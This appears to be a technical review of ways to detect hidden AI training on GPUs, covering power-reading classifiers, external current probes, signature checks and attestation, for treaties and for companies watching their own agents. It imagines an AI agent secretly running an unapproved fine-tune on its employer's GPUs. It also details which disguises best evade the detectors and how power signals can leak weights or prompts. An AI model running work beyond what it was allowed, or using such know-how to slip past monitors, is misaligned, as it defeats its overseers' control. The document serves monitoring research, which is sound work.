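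On average, the classifier detected 95.2% of training under an unseen disguise, or 92.2% with the white-box families included. These averages weight every family equally, so a disguise that almost never works counts as much as one that often does. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. The lowest rate was 59% among the ordinary families and 43% among the white-box ones, and an evader who knew which disguise worked best would face those rates instead of the average.

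The averages also apply only when the defender has already seen the evader's general approach. When the researchers left out one family from the third round, the classifier had still learned from that round's other family, which used the same idea. The column for detection before retraining is a better guide to how the classifier handles a new idea. In the third round, the classifier caught about half of the new disguises before retraining. Detection improved as the collection of disguises grew, and by the fourth round the classifier caught at least 71% of the new disguises before it had seen any of them. White-box access then brought the lowest figure down to 6%.

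Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. That seems fair for an international inspectorate, but the scenario is less far-fetched inside a company, unless the security team keeps the monitor's code out of its agents' reach. The researchers did not let the evader examine the retrained classifier and try again, and they list further white-box rounds as future work. Nobody yet knows whether retraining would gradually put an end to the evasion or whether an evader with fresh access would always find another way to avoid detection.

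The results for several GPUs are the most encouraging for rules on large training runs. On machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training, even when it had not seen the disguise before. The researchers attribute this to the regular, hard-to-hide pattern in which GPUs must exchange data when they train a model together. They write that the classifier learned to recognize this traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in one machine. However, none of the nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier must have detected the traffic indirectly, perhaps through its effects on power and utilization. The evidence is also weaker than for single GPUs because it covers only four families of disguise.

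An agent may need only one GPU to fine-tune a small model. Excluding white-box disguises, the classifier missed an average of 6.2% of disguised training on single GPUs. Its lowest detection rate in the study, 43%, was for white-box disguises of LoRA. The classifier is therefore weakest on the smallest jobs, which are the ones a single agent could most easily start unnoticed.

### What the energy argument shows

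Rahman and Tajdari think that defenders have a lasting advantage because the backward pass makes training use about three times as much energy per token as inference. They expect energy-based features to become more important as evaders learn to defeat the others.

NVML does not count tokens, however. Suppose that a GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second with a model of 8 billion weights. By the rules of thumb given earlier, it could process 25,000 tokens of prompts a second, or train on about 8,300. Its power draw would be about the same either way, so a verifier who saw only a steady 700 watts could not tell whether the chip was training or processing prompts.

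For some kinds of inference, the ratio is reversed, and inference uses more energy per token than training. A GPU that generates a single answer has to fetch every weight from memory for each new token. With 8 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes per token. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it could generate at most about 200 tokens a second. If it drew 300 watts, it would use about 1.5 joules per token, while training at the rate above uses less than 0.1 joules. Companies avoid most of this waste by generating many answers at once, so that each fetch of the weights serves many tokens. But inference has no fixed energy ratio to training, because its energy use per token varies widely with how a company serves its model.

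Even counting operations is difficult from power readings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied an operator who declares some work and secretly does more. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, among other things, so very different amounts of computation can produce the same power trace. From measurements on A100 GPUs, they concluded that power alone constrains hidden computation only weakly. In their worst case, the trace could not rule out hidden work equal to the machine's full capacity over the whole period. The limit became much tighter when the verifier had other information, such as the result of rerunning the declared work under known conditions.

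The energy argument still limits how much training an evader can hide when the verifier knows how much other work the chip did. If a company's inference servers keep a trustworthy count of the tokens they process, and a GPU uses far more energy than those tokens normally require, something else is running on it. The argument is strongest for very large runs, because a developer who hid a frontier training run among other work would have to pay for all that other work, which Rahman and Tajdari conclude would be prohibitively expensive.

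An agent's run may be too small for this to matter. At 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, Tuesday's unapproved LoRA run from the earlier example would take about 12.5 minutes on one GPU, or about a minute and a half on eight. At 700 watts per GPU, it would use about 0.15 kilowatt-hours. Eight GPUs at full power use about 134 kilowatt-hours a day, so the run would account for roughly a thousandth of their daily energy, well within normal day-to-day variation.

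Energy may still be useful as one feature among many. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's Azure data centres in which inference drew less power than training on average, though power alone does not prove what a particular chip is doing. They added a feature for total energy in the third round, and detection rose. But they also added a feature for the link between power and memory and new examples of disguised training in that round, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from energy.

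### False alarms when unapproved training is rare

The earlier example of an inference cluster where 1 in 1,000 jobs was hidden training counted whole jobs, but this classifier labels 30-second windows. A new window starts every 15 seconds on each GPU, so 1,000 GPUs produce a million windows in a little over four hours. If 1 in 1,000 of those windows is unapproved training and the study's error rates hold on this cluster, the classifier would raise 989 correct alarms and about 30,600 false ones in that time.

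For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly a thirtieth of what Rahman and Tajdari measured. Raising the threshold enough to achieve this would also mean missing more training. If the agent used a white-box disguise that lowered the detection rate to 43%, correct alarms would fall to about 430 while false alarms stayed the same.

A sensible team would investigate only after repeated alarms, for example several in a row from the same job. Errors in neighbouring windows are probably correlated, because the windows share half of their data and an inference program that looks like training in one will probably look like training in the next. Three false alarms in a row would therefore probably occur more often than the roughly three times in 100,000 expected if errors were independent. Waiting also leaves less time to act on a short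 run. The LoRA run described above would be over after about five windows on each of the eight GPUs.

If false alarms come mainly from a few programs, the team can also investigate each program once and then tell the monitor to expect it. How well this would work depends on how the errors are distributed across programs, and the published figures give only the overall rate. Somebody would also have to make sure that an agent cannot run its own code under the name of one of those programs.

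On a cluster where an AI company develops models, most of the training the classifier finds will be approved. Suppose half of the million windows are approved training, 1,000 are unapproved training and the rest are other permitted work. The classifier would flag about 494,500 windows of approved training, 989 of unapproved training and 15,300 of other work. Fewer than 1 in 500 flagged windows would be unapproved training. A perfect classifier would barely improve this ratio, because it would still flag all 500,000 windows of approved training.

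The team would therefore have to compare each alarm with a record of who started the job and who approved it. Indiana University's system let staff match GPU use with a job and the user who started it, because Weakley and colleagues stored each GPU's readings in the database of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. Even with cooperative users, the matching was sometimes wrong. When two jobs shared a machine, the system sometimes credited each with the activity of both GPUs. Some jobs on different machines had the same process numbers, and on one cluster the scheduler handed out GPUs in the reverse of the expected order, so records pointed to the wrong chips. The staff worked around these faults, which had mattered to them mainly because they caused errors in usage statistics. In a security team's records, the same faults could attach an alarm to the wrong job, or match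 an agent's unapproved run with somebody else's approval.

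## Measuring the current on a GPU's power cable

No improvement to the classifier in the last section would expose an operator who faked the GPU's readings. Rahman and Tajdari rely on tamper-resistant hardware to prevent such faking, but Kimpson and colleagues point out in their study of power draw that this hardware does not yet exist.

In September 2026 Gargiulo and Kulp tested an alternative, measuring the GPU's current from outside with the verifier's own probe. The operator can still change what the GPU does, but cannot tamper with the probe's readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues generally for keeping verification hardware separate from AI hardware, so that a verifier does not have to rely on the security of the chip it is checking. The disadvantage, according to the same report, is that a verifier can only infer the work from outside measurements, which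 leaves room for error and evasion.

A company that used a probe to watch its own agents would still have to keep them away from the computer that stores the recordings. According to MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, researchers in Kulp's programme read the sensors from the same software notebook that runs jobs on the GPU. That is convenient in a laboratory, but a monitored cluster would need to keep the sensor readings separate from the jobs.

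### What the probe measures

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wound wire with no iron core that closes around the power cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too, which induces a voltage in the coil proportional to the current's rate of change. A circuit adds up this voltage over time to recover the rises and falls of the current. Nobody has to cut the cable or install anything on the computer.

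A steady current induces no voltage, so the coil cannot measure it. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds to fluctuations between 34 hertz (34 cycles a second) and 30 megahertz. It does not measure total energy, so a verifier could not use it alone for the energy comparisons in the last section. It also cannot directly follow the cycle of training steps, which may repeat only about once a second. But the faster fluctuations it detects grow and shrink as the chip moves between phases of a step. Gargiulo and Kulp track the strength of these fluctuations over time, which engineers call the envelope.

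They clamped the coil around all the positive wires of the GPU's auxiliary power cable, so it measured their combined current. Kimpson, who put his probe in the same place, notes that a probe there misses the current a GPU draws through its motherboard slot.

### The recordings and the classifier

All the recordings come from a single NVIDIA H200 NVL. Each lasts five seconds and contains roughly 10 million measurements per second. The ordinary, undisguised part of the collection has 930 recordings:

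- 170 of inference, with ten for each of 17 open-weight language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters
- 510 of training, with ten per model for each of full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation (in which the trainer adds up gradients from several batches before it updates the weights)
- 250 of 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms, copying memory and an idle GPU

The researchers reloaded the model before each recording so that earlier work on the chip would not affect the result. They also used the same batch size and text length for a model's inference as for its ordinary training. The inference consisted entirely of forward passes over whole prompts, as in prefill. Prefill resembles training more than decode does, which makes the test harder in one way, but decode was not tested.

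A program reduced each recording to 30 features. Twenty-two describe how the signal is distributed over slow and fast fluctuations, and eight describe its pattern in time, such as how often it repeats and how long the chip stays quiet. None depends on the absolute size of the signal. The classifier applies two random forests in turn, as Rahman and Tajdari's practical version does.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on models they had not used to fit it. They divided the models into five groups, fitted the forests on four and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested them on every group. On average, the classifier labelled 97% of recordings correctly, with a macro F1 score of 0.955.

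The F1 score combines precision and recall for each class. Precision is the share of recordings given a class's label that belong to that class, and recall is the class's detection rate. With precision *P* and recall *R*, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. The macro F1 is the plain average over the three classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. A classifier that labelled all 930 recordings "training" would be right about the 510 that are training, or 55%, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.24.

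At 97% accuracy, the classifier mislabels about 32 recordings. Its macro F1 is slightly lower than its accuracy, which suggests that it does somewhat worse on the smaller classes, and inference is the smallest. If half of the errors were inference recordings mislabeled as training, the false-positive rate on inference would be about 9%.

### Why the optimizer update stands out

The signal stays fairly even during the forward and backward passes. During the optimizer update, when the chip mostly waits for memory, the fluctuations in the current briefly weaken and shift towards lower frequencies.

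This dip lasts long enough to detect without taking millions of measurements per second. An H200 can move at most about 4.8 terabytes a second to and from its memory, so an update that moves 100 gigabytes takes at least 20 milliseconds. Gargiulo and Kulp found that frequencies above 20 kilohertz contained only about 1.5% of the signal's power during the optimizer update and less than 0.5% during the other phases and inference. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz. The high frequencies are probably weak partly because capacitors and voltage converters on the GPU's circuit board smooth out very rapid changes in current before those changes reach the cable.

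The researchers then tested how many measurements per second the classifier needed. When they kept about 38,000, enough to capture fluctuations up to 19 kilohertz, accuracy was still 95%. A verifier could therefore use much cheaper recording equipment than the researchers did and store far less data.

### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp next acted as an operator disguising training as inference. They tried four broad kinds of disguise on all 17 models, which added 680 recordings. The examples for their "hardened" detector included some of these recordings.

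| Training | Detector fitted without disguises | Hardened, this disguise unseen | Hardened, this model unseen | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Optimizer update split up | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowed down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |
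| LoRA mixed with inference, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 34–69% |

The detection figures are 95% intervals for the average over the 17 models, and they are wide partly because there are so few models. For every disguise except mixed LoRA, the detector caught at least 99% of training when it had examples of the other three disguises. Mixed LoRA's update is so brief that it barely changes features computed over a whole five-second recording.

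The added rule searches the recording for the short dip that an update leaves. If it finds one in a recording that the forest has labelled as inference, it changes the label to training. The resulting detection rate of at least 98% is weaker evidence of how well the method would catch new disguises than the other figures in that column, because the researchers devised the rule to catch this one. They also set the rule's threshold so that it would add no false alarms on the ordinary recordings. When they instead set it on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule did add false alarms.

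Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe makes evasion substantially more difficult than built-in readings do, but the evidence is mixed. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest rate, 43%, was for a white-box disguise, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested none of that kind. Gargiulo and Kulp also say the built-in readings averaged 98.2% against unseen disguises, but that figure is Rahman and Tajdari's overall accuracy. The average against unseen disguises was at most 95.2%. The shorter recording isn't a clear advantage either, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was almost as accurate with five seconds of data as with 30.

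The lack of a white-box test matters most for treaties. The forum post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification* (2026) argues that states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector before accepting it. An evader would then know how it works without stealing anything. That seems right, and it makes the detection rates above more relevant to an evader who has not studied the detector than to a government that helped approve it.

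An outside check by Kimpson gave less favourable results than the original. He downloaded the recordings, reduced them to 200,000 measurements per second and refitted the classifier with 25 features. On Gargiulo and Kulp's data he got 91% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.891. He then applied the refitted detectors to his own recordings, made on the same model of GPU but with a much smaller language model of 168 million parameters. The detector fitted without disguised examples completely missed one of his three runs of hidden training. The hardened detector caught all three, but it also labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training.

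On a server that reads long documents, a detector with that fault would raise false alarms almost constantly. The result is surprising because the inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's collection was also prefill. It comes from one prefill run, and the two sets of recordings differ in filtering, sampling and model size, so it does not prove that hardening always has this effect. But it shows that 100% detection of disguised training can come with many false alarms on permitted work.

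### What evasion costs

Every disguise slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured how many training tokens the GPU processed per second and compared the rate with ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. Across the four models for which they report figures, the rate fell by 28% to 69%, so an evader would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much GPU time to process the same number of tokens.

This slowdown would be a serious problem for a large developer. A run that normally takes 90 days on 10,000 GPUs would take between 125 and 293 days, unless the developer found thousands more GPUs. A longer run would also give the verifier more time to notice it. The disguise that was hardest to detect used LoRA, which restricts the changes a trainer can make to the model, so a developer could not simply substitute it for full training.

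These figures may not hold at that scale. The models fitted on one GPU, and some disguises slowed training much less on the larger models. Splitting up the update, for example, reduced training speed by 56% on a model with 4 billion weights but by 28% on one with about 20 billion. The larger model was also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Nobody has measured the slowdown on a run that spans thousands of GPUs.

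The slowdown matters less for a small run. Tuesday's unapproved LoRA run, from the earlier example, would take about 12.5 minutes on one GPU without disguise. On a model of that size, LoRA mixed with inference ran at about 35% of the speed of full fine-tuning. At the processing speed assumed earlier, the disguised run would take just under an hour. An agent using its employer's GPUs overnight does not pay for the extra 45 minutes, and the employer might not notice them.

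The delay gives the monitor more chances, since an hour contains about 700 five-second windows. But a disguise that works in one window of a job may well work in most of them. The forum post similarly says that a speed penalty deters people who want to make money, but that determined actors with other motives "can pay and they can wait."

### One GPU and a guarded cable

Gargiulo and Kulp tested one GPU, so it is unknown whether a detector fitted on one chip works on another of the same type, let alone on a different design. They are somewhat encouraged by Rahman and Tajdari's success on unfamiliar chips, but that work used nine readings at once rather than a single current. Rahman plans to test physical sensors on several GPUs. His Manifund funding proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, lists six consumer GPUs and a $150 Rogowski coil.

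Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. For gradient accumulation, the researchers chose the number of batches so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds. A verifier who records at random moments may capture no update, and the study does not show how well the classifier would do on such a recording. Longer recordings would help. The jobs also ran in a continuous loop, one at a time, whereas a real GPU starts, stops and switches between jobs. No test combined an unfamiliar model with an unfamiliar disguise, which is what a verifier would face if someone trained a new model in a new way.

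The greatest practical obstacle is physical access. The H200 NVL is a card with its own power cable, but many data-centre GPUs are modules that draw power through a shared circuit board, so there is no separate cable to clamp. Where there is a cable, someone has to install the probe, make sure the operator cannot move or shield it, and protect the recordings on their way to the verifier. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site, and that the probes would need regulation of their own. A company that monitors its own agents already controls the building, so its problem is mainly cost.

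Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, think international agreements will rarely allow a probe on every GPU. They propose measuring the power supplied to a rack or a whole building about ten times a second. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of large, undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. When runs used the strongest of eight disguises, 13% escaped detection over a full day. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result.

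The method looks promising for treaties on large runs, although the power traces came from a simulated data centre. It offers little help against an agent, because the simulation included several small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background even when there was no large run to find. The method would therefore treat an agent's job on a few GPUs as normal.

### Secrets in the signal

A signal that reveals what kind of work a GPU is doing can also reveal details of the model it is running. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, 2021) used a $3 sensor on a GPU's power cable to recover the detailed structure of a neural network. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted weights from a small network with a probe held close to the chip, and picked up traces of a language model's activity from a metre away, through glass. Built-in readings carry this risk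 too. *Energon* (2025) used a GPU's power and temperature to identify families of language and vision models with more than 89% accuracy, so Rahman and Tajdari's description of their readings as privacy-preserving holds better for the training data than for the model's design.

Users' text may also be at risk. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91% of the tokens in short passages from the choice of experts alone. They started with the choices rather than reading them from a power cable, but they name side channels as one way the choices could leak. Kulp's programme at MATS uses an oscilloscope on a GPU's power supply, much the same equipment a verifier would install, to look for ways to steal prompts, responses and weights.

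A company that records its own GPUs already has these secrets, but it would need to guard the recordings as carefully as the models. A company that admits an outside inspector has more to lose. It could reasonably ask for a probe limited to the low frequencies that classification needs, and for a sealed device that passes on only the label and deletes the recording. Gargiulo and Kulp's result at 38,000 measurements per second suggests that such a limit would reduce accuracy only slightly. It is less clear that the limit would protect the model's design, because Maia needed only a very cheap sensor in the same place.

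## Checking a GPU's current against declared work

The classifiers in the last two sections learned from examples what training looks like, and they did worst on training that differed from those examples. In November 2026 Kimpson published a test of the signature check, introduced earlier, in which the verifier checks whether the GPU's current looks like that of the declared work, rather than whether it looks like training. This makes training harder to hide, because disguised training has to look like one of a few specific jobs that the verifier has already recorded, and not just unlike training.

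### The idea behind the signature check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed the check for countries that do not trust each other. They doubted that an ordinary classifier would work in that setting, because the verifier would fit it to measurements from its own chips, while the other country might use different models, different software or chips of its own design. A state could also disguise its training as inference by running it more slowly, and they thought a slowdown of about 20% might be enough.

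They suggested making the recordings on the monitored chips instead. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code and confirm that the chips were doing a permitted job, such as running a particular model on a cluster of 128 H100s. Meanwhile, they would record power draw, network traffic or other outside measurements. After that, they would need only the measurements. If new measurements no longer matched the recorded signature, the inspectors would look at the code again to find out whether the operator had broken the agreement or just changed its software.

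Because any departure from the recordings counts, whatever caused it, nobody has to guess in advance how an operator might disguise training.

The check also exposes less than permanent access to the code would. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to leave much the same signature whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so inspectors could make their recordings with harmless prompts and never see the sensitive ones. The inspectors would still learn valuable secrets while they had access, and might have to live on site for a time with limited communication home. This similarity between signatures is a drawback for a company checking its own agents, because an agent's run on unapproved data would match the signature of the approved run.

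Scher and Thiergart rated the check as highly feasible within two years but ran no experiment. Kimpson found no earlier study that had tried it with signals measured from outside the chip.

### How Kimpson's detector works

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA H200 NVL, in 62 runs over several days. All the AI work used a single language model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Decode, prefill and idling counted as declared work, while training, disguised training and non-AI work counted as undeclared.

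A program cuts the recording into five-second windows and reduces each window to 25 features, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson then fitted a one-class model, which learns from examples of a single category, here declared work. The model is an isolation forest of 500 trees. Each tree splits the example windows by a randomly chosen feature and cut-off value, then splits the resulting groups the same way until most windows are alone. A window with unusual features tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one.

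The forest turns this into a score between 0 and 1. If a window takes *h* splits on average across the trees, and *c* is the average expected for a set of that size, the score is 2^(−*h*/*c*). A window that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and more unusual windows, which take fewer splits, score higher.

The verifier still has to choose the score above which a window counts as too strange. Kimpson made a second set of recordings on a different day, one run of decode and one of idling, and set the threshold at the score that 5% of those windows exceeded. This was 0.629, which corresponds to about two-thirds of the expected number of splits. He used separate recordings because a model usually gives lower scores to the data it was fitted to than to new data of the same kind. The two sets together, which he calls the reference, contain only about 1.4 hours of current measurements.

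For continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold and ends after five in a row fall below it.

### Results on one GPU

Kimpson tried five ways to disguise training, of three broad kinds: sharing the GPU between training and inference, altering the timing of training steps, and limiting the chip's power. The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each disguise, although he had not fitted it to any of the disguises.

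He then ran the check as a monitor over a day of recordings that he had not used to build it. That day contained 192 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds from the first training step to the alarm.

This result is impressive, with two qualifications. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor flagged few windows in the gaps between episodes. The median delay covers only the other 141. Also, all 188 episodes used the same disguise, which alternated training and inference. He tested the other disguises only on recordings made while he was developing the method.

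For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's to the same GPU. He gave it labelled examples of training and of every disguise except the one he was testing.

| Work on the test day | Amount | Signature check | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training | 188 episodes | All detected | All detected |
| Declared decode | 0.475 hours | No alarms | 3 alarms |
| Declared idling | 8.35 hours | 1 alarm | No alarms |
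| Undeclared non-AI work | 0.95 hours | In alarm 99.8% of the time | No alarms |

The classifier was nearly as good at finding training. It detected every window under four of the five disguises, but under the fifth, a form of altered timing, its detection rate fell to 76% in the weakest run. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making recordings on the monitored chip, which helped both detectors. The signature check's advantage is that it reached this level without any examples of training. Its alarms on non-AI work would suit a company worried about mining, although Kimpson's non-AI jobs included no mining. A treaty inspector looking only for training might find these alarms distracting.

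The false-alarm test included too little active work to establish the rate on a busy server. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The test covered less than half an hour of decode and no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each GPU. The true rate could be close to zero or far too high to be practical.

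Permitted and forbidden work also had similar scores. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71. The hidden run closest to declared work had a lowest score of 0.658, which is above the threshold of 0.629. But the threshold depends on two short recordings, and when Kimpson resampled them, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. At the highest of those thresholds, the margin is 0.017.

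Kimpson's equipment may have distorted the idle recording, which largely determined the threshold. The equipment had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for it to sample properly, and such fluctuations show up in a recording as slower ones. They hardly affected the recordings of training, but they may have dominated the recordings of the idle chip, where the current is small. Different equipment could therefore give a different threshold, and he did not test how much that would matter.

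An operator who knew how the detector worked might be able to close such a small gap, and Kimpson did not test disguises that adapt to the detector. The perfect score on 188 episodes is good evidence that the approach can work. It does not show that the signature check is harder to evade than the classifiers, because Kimpson left out LoRA mixed with inference, which had the lowest detection rates in both earlier studies.

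### Loud and silent failures

The check depends entirely on its reference, and Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can spoil it. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work. For example, an operator might declare decode, prefill and idling, but the inspectors forget to record prefill and idling. With such a reference, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and make better recordings.

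Unreliable reference recordings can also make the check miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work. A monitor that fails this way looks the same as a working monitor on an honest operator's GPU, so weeks without an alarm would not show that the operator had run only the declared work.

A verifier can tell a working monitor from one that has failed silently by running a positive control, a job it knows to be training, and checking that the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of undisguised training. A monitor that had failed silently flagged 0.17% of windows, so a single control run would have exposed the failure.

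A monitor can pass this test and still miss hidden training. In another of Kimpson's experiments, a faulty monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed a hidden run completely. Undisguised training differs enough from declared work that even a badly set monitor may catch it, so a good control has to resemble declared work as closely as the training that the verifier is worried about. This partly reduces the method's main advantage, which is that the verifier can build the monitor without any disguised training. The verifier still needs some to test the monitor, and it can only test for disguises that somebody has thought of.

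The verifier must also be sure that the reference contains only permitted work. Kimpson compares this to a method of checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is authentic. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are reading is the code the chips are running. The problem is easier for a company that monitors its own agents, because its security team can start the permitted jobs itself, on a machine that no agent can reach, and repeat the recordings whenever it has doubts.

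### Signatures on supercomputers and inside the GPU

Researchers had matched supercomputer jobs to power signatures for years before Kimpson's study, but the users were not trying to hide anything. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, wanted to find people who misused scientific computers, such as the researchers caught in 2014 mining cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation machine. They put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 CPU-only computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and fitted a random forest to its recordings of standard scientific test programs.

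Copos and Peisert's classifier identified three of the ten programs perfectly when each ran alone and another three well, with F1 scores of 0.89 or more, but its detection rate for one program was only 3%. It did badly on programs whose current stayed nearly constant, which gave it little to recognize. Other jobs on the same rack generally made identification harder, though the programs that used the most power remained recognizable. This suggests that a single rack sensor could detect a large undeclared job but might miss a small one. Copos and Peisert excluded users who try to evade detection, and their classifier could identify only programs it had been trained on.

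Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the work on a single IBM server, with power meters between the machine and the wall socket. They reached a macro F1 of 98% on one version of a set of test programs and 85% on a version that divides the same kinds of calculation among processes that exchange messages. The way a programmer implements a calculation can evidently affect how recognizable it is. They wanted to help a scheduler decide when and where to run each job, so a mistake would only make scheduling less efficient. A verifier who might accuse someone of breaking a treaty needs a much lower error rate.

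Hardware performance counters inside the GPU provide a more detailed signature. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used them to check individual kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. It first recorded a trusted trace of each kernel. During later runs, extra code marked where each kernel began and ended, and could pass on details such as input size so that the checking program could choose the right trace. The checking program compared the new measurements with that trace piece by piece and flagged the kernel after four mismatches in a row.

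Almusaddar and colleagues designed ShadowScope to detect attackers tampering with somebody else's program. When an attacker hijacked a kernel to run other code, ShadowScope detected 96% of cases on average, with a false-positive rate of 9%. When an attacker made a neural network skip some of its layers, it detected 95% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 2%. It detected almost every case of two kinds of attack on the GPU's memory, with false-positive rates of about 4%. It was least accurate on kernels that finished quickly, because the counters took too few readings, and on one such program the false-positive rate rose to 25%.

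This check is finer than Kimpson's because it can show that one step of an approved program is missing. But it relies on counters and markers inside the machine, and Almusaddar and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the counter readings. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a tenant, but not if it is an operator or an agent that has taken over the host. The measurements also slow the program down, so the researchers propose a version built into the chip, with an average slowdown of 4.6%. A verifier could not use that version until a manufacturer built it.

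### Permitted work that changes every day

The signature check suits a cluster that only serves a few models. If Kimpson's results carried over to larger models, the check would raise an alarm within seconds of Tuesday's unapproved LoRA run starting, and the security team could stop the run before it finished.

A research cluster is much less predictable, because staff and agents try new models, software and training methods every day, and many of these jobs run only once. Kimpson's declared work was one model doing three things. He did not test whether the check would work on a research cluster, or how the size of the reference and the effort of recording it would grow with a longer list of declared work.

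Some of Kimpson's findings suggest that this check would be difficult. Every kind of declared work has to be in the reference, and Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to need access to the code again for each new kind. The machine time would be modest, since most of Kimpson's reference runs lasted about 14 minutes. Staff time would be the greater burden, because somebody has to confirm that each new job is what its owner says it is.

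Recordings from one day may not be enough either. In a small side experiment, Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of decode from one day. It flagged 11% of the rest of the same run, but 29% of decode from other days. The full reference, which covers several days, flagged only 0.6%. Spending several days on recordings would be impractical for a team whose experiment finishes the same day it starts.

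A more basic problem is that the reference for a research cluster would have to include approved training, so the check would also accept unapproved training of the same kind. Narrower declarations would let less unapproved training through, but almost every new experiment would raise an alarm. *Minos* (2026), a method for managing power on supercomputers, reduces the work of measuring new programs by sorting them into a limited number of classes with similar behaviour. This is useful for predicting power draw, but in a signature check an unapproved job could fall into an approved class, just as it could match a broad declaration.

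The best evidence on changing work comes from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, grouped about 200,000 jobs from 2021 by the shape of their power draw. Only about 60,000 fell into 119 usable groups. The rest were in groups that were too small or too mixed, or in no group at all. New patterns also kept appearing, and the number of known groups rose from 52 after one month of data to 118 after eleven.

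Karimi and colleagues then tested how well a classifier fitted to past jobs would handle later ones. When fitted to nine months of data, it put 87% of the following week's familiar jobs in the right group, but only 49% of those from the following three months. A second classifier, which could also label a job as unknown, recognized 82% to 91% of unfamiliar jobs as unfamiliar and mistook the rest for kinds it knew. These figures cover only jobs from the 119 groups and leave out most of what ran on the machine.

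To keep up with new kinds of work, Karimi and colleagues planned to search the unknown jobs for new groups every three or four months, with an expert deciding which ones to add. That is frequent enough for managing a supercomputer's energy use, but much too slow for a security team that has to decide the same day whether a job is allowed. Kimpson's probe might do better on the same jobs, because it takes about 200,000 measurements a second, while the Summit team worked with ten-second averages, but new kinds of work would still appear just as often. An AI company would probably get more from the signature check if it ran customer-facing models and research on separate GPUs and checked only the customer-facing ones this way. It would still need another way to check the research GPUs, where an unapproved training run would be hardest to notice.

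## Hardware attestation of the software that runs

The monitors in the last three sections infer a job from its physical traces. Attestation instead relies on a report, signed by the hardware, of the software that was loaded. The report is far more exact than a power trace, because changing a single byte of a measured program changes its entry.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

NVIDIA offers attestation on its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs as part of confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware keeps a customer's code and data secret from whoever runs the machine. The attestation process for a single GPU is the same for both generations, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

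Attestation depends on a private signing key inside the chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that the company fuses this key into each GPU at the factory, and that no software, firmware or host machine ever has access to it. The GPU signs its reports with a key that traces back to this one. NVIDIA issues certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine GPU.

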